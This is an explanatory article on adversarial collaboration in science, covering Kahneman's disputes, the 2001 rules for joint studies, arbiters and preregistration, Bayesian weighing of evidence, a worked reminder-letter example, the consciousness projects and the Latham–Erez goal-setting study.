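# Adversarial collaboration: how rival scientists test their disputes together, and what it has settled

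## What is an adversarial collaboration?

An adversarial collaboration is a study that researchers with opposing views on a question design and publish together. The rivals agree on a test, and each side states in advance what result it expects. They publish the findings jointly even if they still interpret them differently. Many projects add a neutral arbiter whom both sides trust. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel Prize in economics, named the method in 2001. Most of the finished projects are in psychology and a few are in economics, and some large recent ones concern consciousness.

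*Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025), a survey of people who had taken part, describes adversarial collaboration as a way for investigators with clashing models to resolve conflicts by designing studies that test their competing predictions. The Templeton World Charity Foundation (2024), which funds the consciousness projects, adds that a neutral third party usually runs the experiment and analyses the results. Kahneman used the term more loosely. In an interview with Big Think, he included joint articles in which opponents first settle what they agree on and then set out what they don't, without a new experiment. Such an article can clear up a misunderstanding, but only a joint study with predictions stated in advance exposes a theory to a result that its author did not choose.

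### "Angry science"

A researcher who thinks a published paper is wrong will usually write a critique. The author replies, the critic answers with a rejoinder, and the exchange ends there or continues for years. In *Adversarial Collaboration*, a lecture for the website Edge, Kahneman called this "angry science". He had been a target of it since his work with Amos Tversky on errors of judgment began to attract attention. By his count, one critic, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, had been criticizing the work for thirty-seven years.

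Kahneman complained partly about manners (he spoke of "sarcasm for beginners, and advanced sarcasm") but mainly about how the format distorts the argument. A critic typically reduces the opposing position to a caricature, refutes the weakest argument in it, and declares the whole position destroyed. Because the critic has left the better arguments alone, the target has little reason to give way, and hardly anyone concedes anything in replies and rejoinders. In a 2003 memoir, which American Scientist's *Teams of Rivals* (2025) quotes at length, Kahneman wrote that these exchanges had made him lose his objectivity and that he felt diminished by them. He eventually stopped answering hostile papers and refused to review any manuscript that made him angry, a policy that Tversky thought irresponsible.

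In an exchange with Clark and Ferguson in *Adversarial Collaborations*, the social psychologist Lee Jussim replied that the best way to correct the record is to do so directly, and that some errors cannot be corrected by any experiment. His example is the argument, in a well-known review of research on conservatism, that Stalin and Castro could count as conservatives because they defended the status quo once in power. No study could show that to be a mistake; someone has to say that the definition is bad. Jussim still favours joint studies and has taken part in several. But as his objection shows, a joint experiment is useful only where the two sides expect different results.

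Kahneman's own offers to collaborate were not always welcome. By his account, two people he had considered friends wrote a very aggressive comment on his paper about how people evaluate their experiences. He proposed a joint study, but they declined, and one of them said that a controversy would be more interesting. Kahneman then wrote a snide reply, which he had resolved never to do. The day before it was due, he wrote to them again to point out that the exchange would hurt all their reputations, and they accepted his suggestion to write one joint piece in place of the reply and rejoinder.

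The lecture doesn't name the two, but the story closely resembles the history of the *Joint Comment on "When Does Duration Matter in Judgment and Decision Making?"* by Ariely, Kahneman and Loewenstein (2000). They disagreed about "duration neglect", the tendency of people looking back on an experience, such as a painful medical examination, to ignore how long it lasted. According to the editor's note, Kahneman wrote a comment on Ariely and Loewenstein's article and they wrote a response, but all three then worried that the separate pieces exaggerated their differences. The joint version begins with the points on which they agreed completely, including that people do weigh duration once something draws their attention to it. It then covers points of partial agreement, followed by the disagreements, which they argue in alternating passages. Kahneman wrote at the end that he had probably changed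 more than he thought, and the other two said that their position had shifted as well. They still disagreed mainly about how often the neglect leads people into bad choices outside the laboratory, and they did not think that further studies could easily settle this.

### From 1988 to the present

The practice is older than its name. Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people do better when they help to set their own goals. In 1988 they published a series of experiments that they had designed together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as mediator. In a column for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, Christopher Castille reports that this appears to be the first published case in psychology. He adds that the article was also unusual because the three disclosed the experimenters' mistakes and each closed with a separate commentary.

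Kahneman did not know about the earlier work by Latham, Erez and Locke. He ran a joint study of regret with two friends, Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec, which appeared in 1998, and drew up rules for the procedure. In July 2001, *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman introduced adversarial collaboration under that name as a new method. Locke corrected them, and in November the same journal printed an *Erratum* admitting that the method, "though good, is not new", with apologies to Latham, Erez and Locke.

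Mellers and colleagues hoped that joint studies would become the norm, but for a long time almost nobody took up the idea. Isch and colleagues list 17 published projects from 1988 to 2024, six from before 2010 and ten from 2015 onwards. The rise coincides with psychology's replication crisis, the discovery that many published findings did not hold up when other laboratories repeated the experiments. Kahneman spoke of a "great flowering" after the crisis. That seems an overstatement for ten papers in ten years, even allowing for projects the list misses because they never used the name or were never published. American Scientist still called the practice rare at the end of 2025.

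The replication crisis got psychologists used to committing themselves publicly before they collected data. Kahneman wanted to go further and make every replication an adversarial collaboration with the author of the original study. By his own account, this made him unpopular with the replicators, who thought anyone should be able to repeat a study from its published method.

The consciousness projects used the method on a much larger scale. Planning for the first began in 2018. It involved 42 scientists (The New York Times, 2025), tested two rival theories of consciousness, and published its results in *Nature* on 30 April 2025. It is one of five such projects, which according to Kahneman have a total budget of twenty million dollars. Meanwhile the method had spread beyond laboratories. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, ran a trial in which people worried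 about AI as a threat to humanity and people sceptical of the threat tried to find out together why they disagreed. *From rivals to partners* (2025), published late that year, made the case for the method to ecologists and evolutionary biologists.

### Arbiters, preregistration and registered reports

An arbiter records the rivals' predictions, settles disputes between them and often controls the data. In the 2001 study, Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig, a frequent co-author of Gigerenzer's, disagreed about why people make a certain error in judging probabilities. Both badly wanted to win, and neither entirely trusted the other. They both trusted Barbara Mellers, so she served as arbiter, collected the data and appears as first author. Friends can often do without an arbiter, as Kahneman did in the study of regret.

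Preregistration means publishing the predictions and the analysis plan before collecting the data. *Notes From an Extended Adversarial Collaboration* (Cowan et al., 2020) describes several years of joint work by three laboratories with different theories of working memory, the limited information a person can hold in mind during a task. The laboratories tested, for instance, how well people remember letters while doing arithmetic. They preregistered their predictions, methods and analysis plans, so no laboratory could say afterwards that it had expected something else.

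In a registered report, a journal accepts an article on the strength of its methods, before anyone knows the results. Jussim gives an example in his exchange with Clark and Ferguson. He and three colleagues repeated a much-cited 2012 experiment that had found science faculty biased against women applying for a job. Two of the four doubted that the finding would hold up, and the other two thought it more likely to, though probably in a weaker form. They submitted the full plan, for three studies with much larger samples, and the journal *Meta-Psychology* provisionally accepted it. The data then showed the opposite of the original finding, a bias against men. Because acceptance did not depend on the results, neither pair had to fear that an unwelcome answer would go unpublished.

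A study can use all of these devices and still not be adversarial. As American Scientist points out, preregistration doesn't limit how a team chooses its methods or require it to include anyone who would have chosen differently. Like-minded researchers can therefore preregister a test that was already likely to support their view.

### Peer review, red teams and debates

In an adversarial collaboration, the critic has to help design the test and publish the result under his or her own name. One participant told Isch and colleagues that the project began when a collaborator offered to do a joint study instead of writing a comment on the team's paper. Peer reviewers are critics too, but they normally see a study when it is finished and too late to redesign. They make no prediction of their own, and their names aren't on the paper if it turns out to be wrong. A registered report helps by moving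 the review to the planning stage, but the reviewers still have nothing at stake.

Technology companies employ in-house critics, called red teams, to find flaws in their own products. The opposing members of a joint study also look for faults, and American Scientist treats the two groups as much the same. But a red team's work is done once it finds the flaw. Its members need not hold a rival theory or say what evidence would count against one, and they do not share authorship of the work they criticize.

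A public debate differs even more from an adversarial collaboration. The speakers use evidence they already have and address an audience that tends to reward quickness and treat any concession as a defeat. Kahneman said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Psychologist's Studio* that onlookers also score a published reply and rejoinder like a boxing match and learn very little. Rivals who run an experiment together have to commit themselves before either knows the result.

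### Three aims

People who praise adversarial collaboration and people who are disappointed by it often have different purposes in mind. The most obvious purpose is to find out which side is right, which requires a test on which the two theories predict different results and an outcome clear enough to fit only one of them. None of the three joint experimental projects Kahneman took part in produced such an outcome. The results were messy, and each time both sides made predictions that failed.

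He found this disappointing at first but later came to think it both likely and desirable. He argued that researchers unknowingly pick experiments that favour their own theory, whereas a rival will push for the experiments that the theory handles worst. A joint study is therefore likely to reveal weaknesses on both sides. Three projects by one scientist are weak evidence for a general rule, but the mechanism is plausible, and it suggests that a study with no winner may still have been a good test.

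A second aim is to find out when each side is right. The circumstances that decide this are called boundary conditions, and Kahneman and Gary Klein worked together to find them for expert intuition. Klein was known for studying the intuition of experts, which he admired, and Kahneman for showing how intuition goes wrong. Both were plainly right some of the time. After six or seven years of discussion, and despite objections from colleagues on both sides, they published an article that set out three conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. Kahneman remarked that even so they "did not really agree". Klein still delighted in stories of bureaucratic rules that lead to stupid mistakes, and Kahneman in stories of smug experts who fail embarrassingly.

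A third aim is to change the rivals' minds, but Kahneman had learned early not to count on it. In the 1980s he and his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, disagreed about the role of attention in a visual effect they were studying together. He designed an experiment, and she agreed that the result he expected would contradict her theory. He got that result, but within minutes she had reconciled it with her view. This happened repeatedly, until she designed a test of his theory, it went against him, and he did the same. Kahneman joked that an unwelcome result adds 15 points to a person's IQ. He explained that it is hard to reason forward from a theory to a surprising result, because that takes an extra twist nobody has thought of yet, but easy to work back from a known result to a slightly adjusted theory. If he is right, someone who loses a fair test can break a promise to accept the result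 and still be acting in good faith.

According to PsyPost's *Consciousness remains a mystery after major theory showdown*, he gave the consciousness researchers the same warning, telling them not to expect anyone to change their mind even if the results decisively favoured one theory. Mellers and colleagues had already defined success as joint work that produced surprising results, insightful discussion and new hypotheses to test, without requiring anyone to change their mind. A sceptic might call that standard convenient, since almost any competent study would meet it.

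The better reply is that other scientists are watching too. American Scientist argues, following the philosopher Imre Lakatos, that a theory falls when the wider community of scholars gives up on it, even if its champions never do. Kahneman's example was behavioural priming, the claim that slight cues alter what people do. For instance, people led to think about old age are supposed to walk more slowly. Replications discredited much of this work. Kahneman, who had relied on it in a bestselling book, publicly retracted the chapter, then noticed that his view of how the mind works had not changed at all. He said that the priming researchers never conceded, but that everyone now knows a graduate student would be unwise to bet a career on a priming study.

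## How do rivals set up and run a joint study?

The best-known instructions are the eight suggestions in Mellers and colleagues' 2001 article. Kahneman drafted the original rules, and he, Hertwig and Mellers revised them after their own difficult project. They offered the list as advice that would have improved their experience, so it partly reflects what went wrong.

### The eight suggestions of 2001

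A researcher who is tempted to write a critique of a recent paper, or to run an experiment that refutes it, should consider offering the other side a joint study instead. If their theories are far apart, or their laboratories run experiments very differently, the rivals should also ask a colleague they both trust to act as arbiter. Heterodox Academy, an American group that campaigns for open debate in universities, warns in its guide *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* that the method probably works less well when people disagree about values or about what counts as evidence. Even then, the rivals may find a factual question within the larger disagreement.

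Next, the rivals agree on a first study. Each should look for results that would change their mind at least a little, and explain beforehand how they would interpret an unfavourable result. This takes more candour than academic argument usually does. The Brains Blog's *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* (2021) contrasts a lawyer, who produces a new reason whenever an old one fails, with an open interlocutor, who shows opponents exactly which reasons to attack. Two rivals who argued like lawyers could not design a test, because neither would admit that any result counted against their side. The arbiter writes the predictions down to prevent later quarrels about who expected what. Kahneman recalled that he and Hertwig had argued over exactly which predictions they had committed to, and that "a lot of notetaking is necessary".

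The third suggestion is that if the rivals disagree about unpublished data, the first study should include a replication that both accept. Hertwig's case rested partly on an unpublished experiment with students in Munich, and the joint study tested the same wording again.

Kahneman regarded the fourth suggestion as the key one. Both sides accept in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each may then propose one more experiment. People who dislike a result quickly find reasons to discount it, as Kahneman and Treisman had done, and sometimes the reasons are good. A further experiment turns those reasons into a prediction that could prove wrong. The limit of one experiment each also matters. Mellers and colleagues could easily imagine more, but they stopped after the one extra study per side they had agreed on.

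The rivals also agree at the outset to publish one article under everyone's names. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and the conclusions that both sides accept. If the rivals still disagree about important points, each writes a separate discussion, and the arbiter enforces a length limit set in advance. An author who wants more room adds a footnote saying where to find the rest. This lets them publish the results without first agreeing on what they mean.

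The sixth suggestion gives the arbiter control of the data. If one side refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other side alone, and the article should report what happened. This prevents either rival from suppressing an unwelcome result by withdrawing.

The last two suggestions are that the rivals work quickly and to agreed deadlines, since delay "is likely to breed discord", and that the arbiter have the casting vote on where to send the article. The arbiter should also warn editors that demands for major revisions could create impossible problems, since a reviewer who wants a different emphasis may reopen a sentence that took the rivals weeks to agree on.

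### What later projects added

In 2001 the predictions were in the arbiter's notes. Preregistering predictions lets anyone check them, and the Templeton World Charity Foundation describes preregistration as a requirement for all sides. In *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom* (Diehl, Revers and colleagues, 2025), two researchers who had published a disputed study of students' attitudes to free speech worked with two critics of its conclusions and an impartial referee. They preregistered a table comparing the two sides' predictions. For instance, the original researchers expected students to be more willing to restrict conservative speakers than progressive ones, while the critics expected no difference.

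The original researchers also preregistered that they would regard 20% support for a restriction as a problem, a benchmark the article concedes is somewhat arbitrary. 23% of students would cancel a talk presenting research that supported a conservative view, and 19% would withdraw the speaker's teaching offer. Applied strictly, the benchmark makes only the first figure a problem, although the two differ by just four points. Setting a benchmark in advance stops people from changing it later, but doesn't make it scientifically meaningful.

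Registered reports largely solve the problem of reviewers who demand major revisions. Under the guidelines of the publisher Taylor & Francis, authors must then follow the accepted plan exactly and interpret the results sensibly, and the finished article must still pass quality checks. Isch and colleagues recommend the format to rivals because joint studies tend to produce qualified conclusions, which a reviewer looking for a striking finding may mark down.

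The consciousness projects had scientists other than the rivals do the work. In the first project, six laboratories with no commitment to either theory collected the data (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*). Kahneman had heard that some theorists found it quite disconcerting to give up control. The theorists also had to sign a commitment to take seriously any result that challenged their theory. Kahneman predicted that they would go back on it, but a signed promise makes it easier for outsiders to notice when someone breaks it. Smaller projects have used similar agreements, and one participant told Isch and colleagues that everyone had agreed to go ahead with the paper whichever model the data supported.

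Kahneman also mentioned protocols for rivals who differ in rank and status. A participant in the survey by Isch and colleagues had felt anxious at the start because the colleague who proposed the project was "roughly 10 times more accomplished". Someone in that position may give way on the design for reasons unrelated to the science. The 2001 rules already give the weaker party some protection through written predictions, the right to a separate discussion and an arbiter who settles disagreements. Survey participants also advised including junior researchers, who are often less attached to the theories, and making sure that people at several career stages on both sides have something to gain. In one project, a junior researcher spent time in the rival laboratory and worked with a junior colleague there on studies that might explain why the two laboratories' results differed.

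The published protocols differ most in how they judge the results. Mellers and colleagues required only that the results would shift the rivals' views somewhat. Melloni and colleagues specified which outcomes would count for or against each theory, and treated a failed prediction as less conclusive if it might only reflect the limits of the instruments. In *Accelerating Scientific Progress Through Bayesian Adversarial Collaboration*, Corcoran, Hohwy and Friston (2023) propose scoring theories by how well they predict the data and adding up the evidence across studies, instead of searching for a decisive test. A later consciousness project has adopted their scheme, according to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*.

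Large projects with many laboratories probably can't follow the 2001 advice to do everything quickly. Melloni and colleagues expected their project to last three years, but it took seven from the first meeting to the main publication, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

### An invented example: the reminder letter

Suppose two teams of health researchers disagree about reminder letters. The proponents believe a letter raises the share of people who get vaccinated from 40% to 44%. The sceptics believe it makes no difference. The two teams choose an arbiter and agree to run a trial.

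The two teams first have to settle what counts as being vaccinated. Open science rules alone would let each team pick the definition that suits it. *Keep your enemies close*, an article in favour of joint studies, finds this weakness throughout behavioural research. The proponents might prefer to count appointments, which a letter could easily increase, and the sceptics might prefer to count only vaccinations within a week, which few people would manage. They agree to count vaccinations recorded in the health register within 90 days of the posting date. A computer randomly assigns people to receive the letter or not, and the teams count everybody in their assigned group, including those who never open the letter. The proponents write the letter, so they can't complain afterwards that it was a bad one. Both teams also accept in writing that the register is complete enough for the purpose.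 This is an auxiliary assumption, meaning one that the test needs but neither team's theory contains.

The next question is how many people to include. The teams want 80% power, meaning that if the letter really does add four points, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. They also accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none. The standard formula gives the number of people in each group:

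n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.40 × 0.60 + 0.44 × 0.56) / 0.04² ≈ 2,400

The 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% risk and the 80% power, the middle bracket measures how much vaccination varies from person to person, and 0.04 is the difference in dispute. With 2,400 people in each group, the 95% interval, which is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, extends about 2.8 percentage points above and below the result. The teams can now write down what they will conclude from each possible result.

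| Vaccination in the letter group, compared with the other group | Effects inside the 95% interval | What both teams agree to conclude |
|---|---|---|
| More than 6.8 points higher | Neither 0 nor 4 | The letter works better than either team expected. |
| 2.8 to 6.8 points higher | 4 but not 0 | The letter raises vaccination. The sceptics withdraw their claim. |
| 1.2 to 2.8 points higher | Both 0 and 4 | The trial has not settled the dispute. Neither team cites it as support. |
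| Between 2.8 points lower and 1.2 points higher | 0 but not 4 | The letter does not add four points. The proponents withdraw that figure, but a smaller benefit remains possible. |
| More than 2.8 points lower | Neither 0 nor 4 | The letter reduces vaccination, and both teams were wrong. |

The trial has about a 17% chance of ending in the middle row even if one of the teams is exactly right, and about a 42% chance if the true effect is two points, halfway between their predictions. The teams therefore decide before the trial what they would do after such a result. Detecting a two-point effect with the same power would take about 9,500 people in each group. If the teams can't afford that, they may prefer to leave the question open.

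The sceptics would like the fourth row to state that the letter does nothing, but a trial of this size cannot distinguish no effect from a very small one. Melloni and colleagues had a similar problem, because a classical statistical test can never establish that there is no difference. They added Bayesian statistics, which compare how well rival predictions fit the data. For the letter, this method replaces the rows with a sliding scale. A two-point result fits both predictions equally well. A three-point result is about seven times as likely if the proponents are right as if the sceptics are, and a four-point result about fifty times as likely. Two separate trials that each found three points would together also favour the proponents by about fifty to one.

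Finally, each team may propose one further trial. If the sceptics lose, they might suspect that the letter only hurried people who would have got vaccinated anyway, and propose a trial that counts vaccinations after a year. If the proponents lose, they might blame the season and propose sending the letter again in autumn. Under the 2001 rules, each team would have to predict the new result before seeing it.

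### Who holds the power?

Mellers and colleagues let a single arbiter collect the data, settle disputes over design, write much of the article and cast the deciding vote on the choice of journal. They required that both sides trust this person but gave no procedure for choosing or replacing them. In the letter dispute, each team could propose three names and strike out any on the other's list, but a small field may contain nobody whom both sides trust. The arbiter also needs patience more than brilliance. Arbiters surveyed by Isch and colleagues had paused heated meetings, negotiated with the two sides in separate email threads and chased busy people about deadlines.

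It is also unclear who should analyse the data. An arbiter may be neutral about the theories and still want a publishable result, or come to like one side better. One arbiter in the survey therefore hid from herself which condition was which until she had analysed the data and written up the results. The consciousness researchers seem to have changed their minds about who should do the analysis. Melloni and colleagues had listed the two leading theorists as members of the data analysis team, but Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report that they kept the theories' proponents out of both data collection and analysis. The theorists gave their own interpretations in separate parts of the discussion. In the later consciousness project, the theorists' teams help to cross-check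 the analyses. Excluding the rivals guards against bias, but it may also exclude the people most likely to spot an error that hurts their side.

A rival who wants to withdraw is harder to deal with. The 2001 rules let the arbiter publish without the missing side, but readers then lose the objections that a joint article should contain. Registered reports offer a weaker safeguard. The journal Collabra: Psychology requires authors to agree that, if they withdraw after acceptance in principle, the journal may publish a short summary of the planned study under the heading "Withdrawn Registrations", which at least leaves a public record. Neither rule can force people to keep working together, and Isch and colleagues found one project whose members gave up on a joint article and published separate papers. The two teams in the letter dispute could agree at the start to print in full the predictions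 of anyone who leaves, along with a reply of fixed length if that person wants to write one.

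## When can an experiment decide between two theories?

In 1919 physicists came close to a decisive test, when two expeditions measured how far the sun's gravity bends starlight. Einstein's theory predicted 1.75 arc seconds (an arc second is 1/3,600 of a degree) and Newton's predicted 0.87. The expeditions reported 1.98, with a margin of error of 0.18, and 1.61, with a margin of 0.45. Newton's figure falls outside both margins, but Einstein's also falls just outside the narrower one. Negro uses the case in *(Dis)confirming Theories of Consciousness and Their Predictions* to illustrate what the philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a severe test, one whose result is very likely if the hypothesis is true and very unlikely if it is false.

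Psychologists can rarely arrange this, because few of their theories predict a number. Most predict only that one group will score higher than another, and a worthless theory would get that right about half the time.

### Auxiliary assumptions

To derive a prediction from a theory, researchers have to add auxiliary assumptions, such as that a questionnaire measures what it is meant to or that the participants understood the instructions. If the prediction fails, the theory or at least one of these assumptions must be false, but the failure doesn't show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after Pierre Duhem and Willard Quine. If the trial of reminder letters described above found no difference, the letter might be useless, or it might have sent people to pharmacies whose vaccinations the register missed.

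According to Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness*, this is why a theory's main proponents are very unlikely to change their minds, whatever an experiment finds. The article adds that this may not be a bad thing, since science thrives on a diversity of ideas. But if proponents can blame every failure on an auxiliary assumption, no result can refute their theory, so scientists need some way to tell a good defence from an excuse.

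Lakatos proposed a way to judge how scientists defend a theory. He divided a theory into a core, which its supporters will not give up, and a surrounding belt of auxiliary assumptions, which they revise when a prediction fails. He thought it could be rational to protect the core like this. He called a research programme progressive if its revised versions make new predictions and at least some of these come true, and degenerating otherwise. Suppose the sceptics in the letter trial lose, and reply that the letter only hurried people who would have got vaccinated anyway. Their reply implies that the gap between the groups will close in time. If it does, everyone has learned something from their defence. If it doesn't, and they then blame the wording without predicting what a different wording would do, they are only protecting their theory.

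A prediction in this sense can be about a fact that is already known. Astronomers had long known of an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein's theory explained it, though he had not built the theory to do so, and Lakatos came to count this as a successful prediction. By the same reasoning, a rival who revises a theory to fit the result of a joint study can't claim that result as support for the revision.

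Lakatos's criterion takes years to apply, and he thought that only a better research programme, not an experiment, could finally displace a degenerating one. The criterion therefore gives rivals little help when their results first come in.

### Treisman, Kahneman and the 15 IQ points

Kahneman suggested to Anne Treisman that they present their joint work in two consecutive 25-minute slots at the November meeting of the Psychonomic Society. Treisman objected that they did not agree on what the work meant. Kahneman asked whether she didn't believe in the scientific method, and said they had plenty of time before November to find out by experiment who was right. They ran the critical tests, but each scientist explained away the results they had agreed would refute them. They gave two good talks anyway, "somehow finessing the disagreement", but took another eight years to publish the experiments.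 Kahneman said that his faith in his "naive version of the scientific method" never recovered.

He did not think that either of them had cheated. The 15 extra IQ points come from hindsight, and a serious test is one whose unwelcome result is hard to explain away beforehand. A scientist who agrees to such a test doesn't expect that result. Since it does seem to follow from her opponent's theory, the easiest course is to concede provisionally that it would support that theory. When she later takes the concession back, she thinks her only mistake was failing to notice that the experiment could not prove anything.

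In the same lecture Kahneman gave a less flattering explanation of why beliefs survive, arguing that people accept reasons because they already believe the conclusion. He cited experiments by the psychologist Lee Ross in which participants guessed which of several suicide notes were genuine, and the researchers told them how well they had done. Those who heard that they had done well came to think of themselves as more empathetic, and they kept that opinion even after the researchers said the scores had been mixed up. On this account, a scientist whose theory lost would keep it even without a good new argument. Nobody can tell from a new argument alone whether it is an insight or a rationalization, so the 2001 rules let each side propose a further experiment.

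Kahneman also noticed that he took a challenge seriously only if the experiment was done his way, preferably with each participant seeing just one version of a question. Rivals should ask each other about these preferences early, since a scientist can agree on what a theory predicts and still dismiss any result from the other side's methods.

### How far should a result move the rivals?

Bayes' rule gives the change in credence that a result justifies. In its odds form, for two theories A and B:

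odds on A after the result = odds on A before it × (probability of the result if A is true ÷ probability of the result if B is true)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Suppose one scientist gives theory A a credence of 0.90, a critic gives it 0.10, and both regard B as the only alternative. They agree that one result has a probability of 0.2 if A is true and 0.8 if B is true. If the experiment produces that result, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4.

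- Supporter: odds of 9 × 1/4 = 2.25, which is a credence of 2.25/3.25 ≈ 0.69
- Critic: odds of 1/9 × 1/4 = 1/36, which is a credence of 1/37 ≈ 0.03

The supporter has lost much confidence but still thinks A more likely than not. The gap between the two has shrunk only from 0.80 to about 0.67. Both did exactly what the rule requires, though an onlooker might suspect one of them of stubbornness.

Now suppose both also thought beforehand that the test had an even chance of being invalid, and that an invalid test gives this result half the time whichever theory is true. The result then has probability 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.35 under A, and 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65 under B. The likelihood ratio is now about 0.54, much closer to 1, so both change their beliefs less.

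| | Before the result | After it, if both trust the test | After it, if both half trust the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter's credence in A | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Critic's credence in A | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Gap | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The supporter and the critic can also reasonably come to disagree about the test, even though at first they disagreed only about the theory. Both began by giving the test a 50% chance of being valid. The result surprised the supporter, who should now lower that chance to about 34%, while the critic, who expected the result, should raise it to about 60%.

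Supporters who discount an unfavorable result because they doubt the test must also discount a favorable one. A favorable result would have raised a supporter's credence to 0.97 if they trusted the test, but only to 0.94 if they half trusted it. A supporter who would have claimed 0.97 after a success cannot consistently cite doubts about the test after a failure.

Scientists tend to credit a success to the whole theory and blame a failure on an auxiliary assumption, a habit Chis-Ciure (2026) calls a one-way ratchet in *No Support Beyond Reach*. He proposes that a success should count in favour of some part of a theory only if the matching failure would have counted against that part. Before collecting data, the rivals would write down which part of each theory every possible result bears on, and how good the data must be before anyone draws the conclusion. Theorists could still revise their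 theories afterwards, but the old failure would stay on record, and the revised theory would keep the earlier support only for the parts they had not changed.

One objection is that when a prediction fails, the blame should often fall mainly on a shaky auxiliary assumption. Chis-Ciure agrees, and does not require the gain from a success to equal the loss from a failure. But a theorist could then satisfy the rule by putting the theory's core at negligible risk, so the rule needs to be combined with a measure of how much each result counts.

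### Adding up evidence across experiments

Corcoran and colleagues offer such a measure in their proposal for Bayesian adversarial collaboration. They argue that too much concern with falsifying theories has held the method back in neuroscience, because it makes any study that cannot refute a theory seem wasted. Such a study can still contribute if the aim is to accumulate evidence. Three independent tests like the one above, all going against A, would together favour B by 64 to 1 and lower even the supporter's probability for A from 0.90 to about 0.12.

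In the *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, researchers build a statistical model for each theory, with starting assumptions taken from the predictions the theory's proponents have registered. They fit every model to the same data and calculate its model evidence, which is the probability of the observed data under that model. The theory whose model gives the data the highest probability gains the most support.

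This scoring rewards precision. Suppose one theory predicts an effect between 0 and 10 points, and its rival predicts one between 4 and 5. An effect of 4.5 would favor the precise theory by ten to one, because the vague theory's probability is spread over a range ten times as wide. An effect of 7 would rule out the precise theory.

Deciding between verbal theories is difficult because someone must first turn them into numbers. In the blind-spot study, people judge distances across the small area of the visual field where the eye has no receptors. Integrated information theory (IIT) predicts that space will seem smaller there, while a rival theory predicts either no change or a modest shrinkage. Neither side said how large the effect should be, so a small shrinkage would fit both theories, and whoever chooses the numbers for the models will partly determine which one the result favors.

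Debrouwere and Rosseel (2022), in *The Conceptual, Cunning, and Conclusive Experiment in Psychology*, doubt that better scoring or stricter procedure can help much. The ideal experiment in physics tests a concept ingeniously and conclusively. They argue that psychologists who copied this ideal have produced uninformative and frivolous experiments, because psychology is fundamentally incompatible with science driven by theoretical hypotheses. They think this also weakens the case for preregistration, replication and stricter statistics, and that the time would be better spent on other kinds of empirical research. If they are right, single conclusive experiments in psychology will be rare however carefully rivals design them. The messy results of Kahneman's collaborations fit that view. But many disputes between psychologists are about plainer matters, such as whether a certain wording reduces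 people's errors, and a joint study can answer these questions without deciding between two theories of the mind.

### Choosing a test

Rivals should estimate the likelihood ratio before they commit to a design. If a result has a probability of 0.5 under one theory and 0.4 under the other, even a flawless experiment will hardly change anyone's mind. They should also check the auxiliary assumptions. If a preliminary check raised both rivals' confidence in the test above from 50% to 90%, the same result would lower the supporter's confidence in the theory to 0.73 instead of 0.83. A larger sample would not remove doubt about these assumptions.

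Repeating a doubtful test helps less than varying it. If four half-trusted tests, each with its own possible flaw, all went against A, the supporter's credence in A would fall to about 0.43, but only to about 0.55 if all four shared one possible flaw.

Finding a test that matters to both theories is harder. Negro argues that a prediction tests a theory less strongly the more auxiliary assumptions separate it from the theory's core, and researchers still dispute how central the predictions in the first large consciousness experiment were. Joint studies are especially prone to this problem because every theory has to make some prediction about the experiment. In *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) warn that the search for a test all sides can address may end in a compromise that is peripheral to the theories.

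Their own experiment illustrates the drift. It tests the theory that what a person consciously sees can change only through active inference, which includes moving the eyes or shifting attention to reduce uncertainty. A direct test would remove all active inference and check whether experience still changes, but that may be impossible without making the participant unconscious. The researchers therefore test the weaker prediction that experience changes later when there is less active inference. Participants watch a moving pattern that makes a stationary target vanish from awareness. The target should reappear sooner if they move their eyes towards it than if they keep their eyes still while the display shifts to give them the same view.

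The two theories competing with active inference predict a difference in the same direction or none at all, and with less confidence. A failed prediction would therefore count against active inference more than a successful one would support it. Suppose active inference gives the faster return a probability of 0.95 and a rival gives it 0.6. A faster return would favour active inference over that rival by only about 1.6 to 1, while its absence would favour the rival by 8 to 1.

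Robinson and colleagues' remedy is to run several experiments, each testing the central claims of a different theory. The theorists state in advance how confident they are in each prediction, and the group weights the results accordingly. This puts each theory at serious risk at least once, mostly in the experiment designed around it. The researchers must wait to judge the theories until they have finished all the experiments and combined the results, which can take years.

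## What did the first collaborations in psychology find?

### Goals that people help to set

By the mid-1980s psychologists broadly agreed that people perform better with a specific, difficult goal than when just asked to do their best. They disagreed about whether it matters who sets the goal. Latham had found in several studies that it makes almost no difference, as long as the goals are equally difficult. Erez had found that people who had no say in their goal were less committed to it and did worse.

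Latham, Erez and Locke searched the procedures behind the two sets of results for differences that could explain the conflict. For example, some participants had discussed the goal in a group, some had set their own goal before they received a harder one, and the experimenters had introduced the goals in different ways. The three then designed four experiments to find out which differences mattered. Assistants who did not know the hypotheses ran the sessions, which was especially useful because the experimenter's manner turned out to be the main cause of the conflicting results.

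Experimenters in Erez's studies had assigned goals curtly, without explaining them, while Latham's had given reasons. This difference accounted for most of the conflict between their findings. In the joint experiments, people who received a goal with an explanation did about as well as people who had helped to set theirs, while people who received a curt instruction did worse. Both researchers' results were sound, but they had used the term "assigned goal" for two different treatments.

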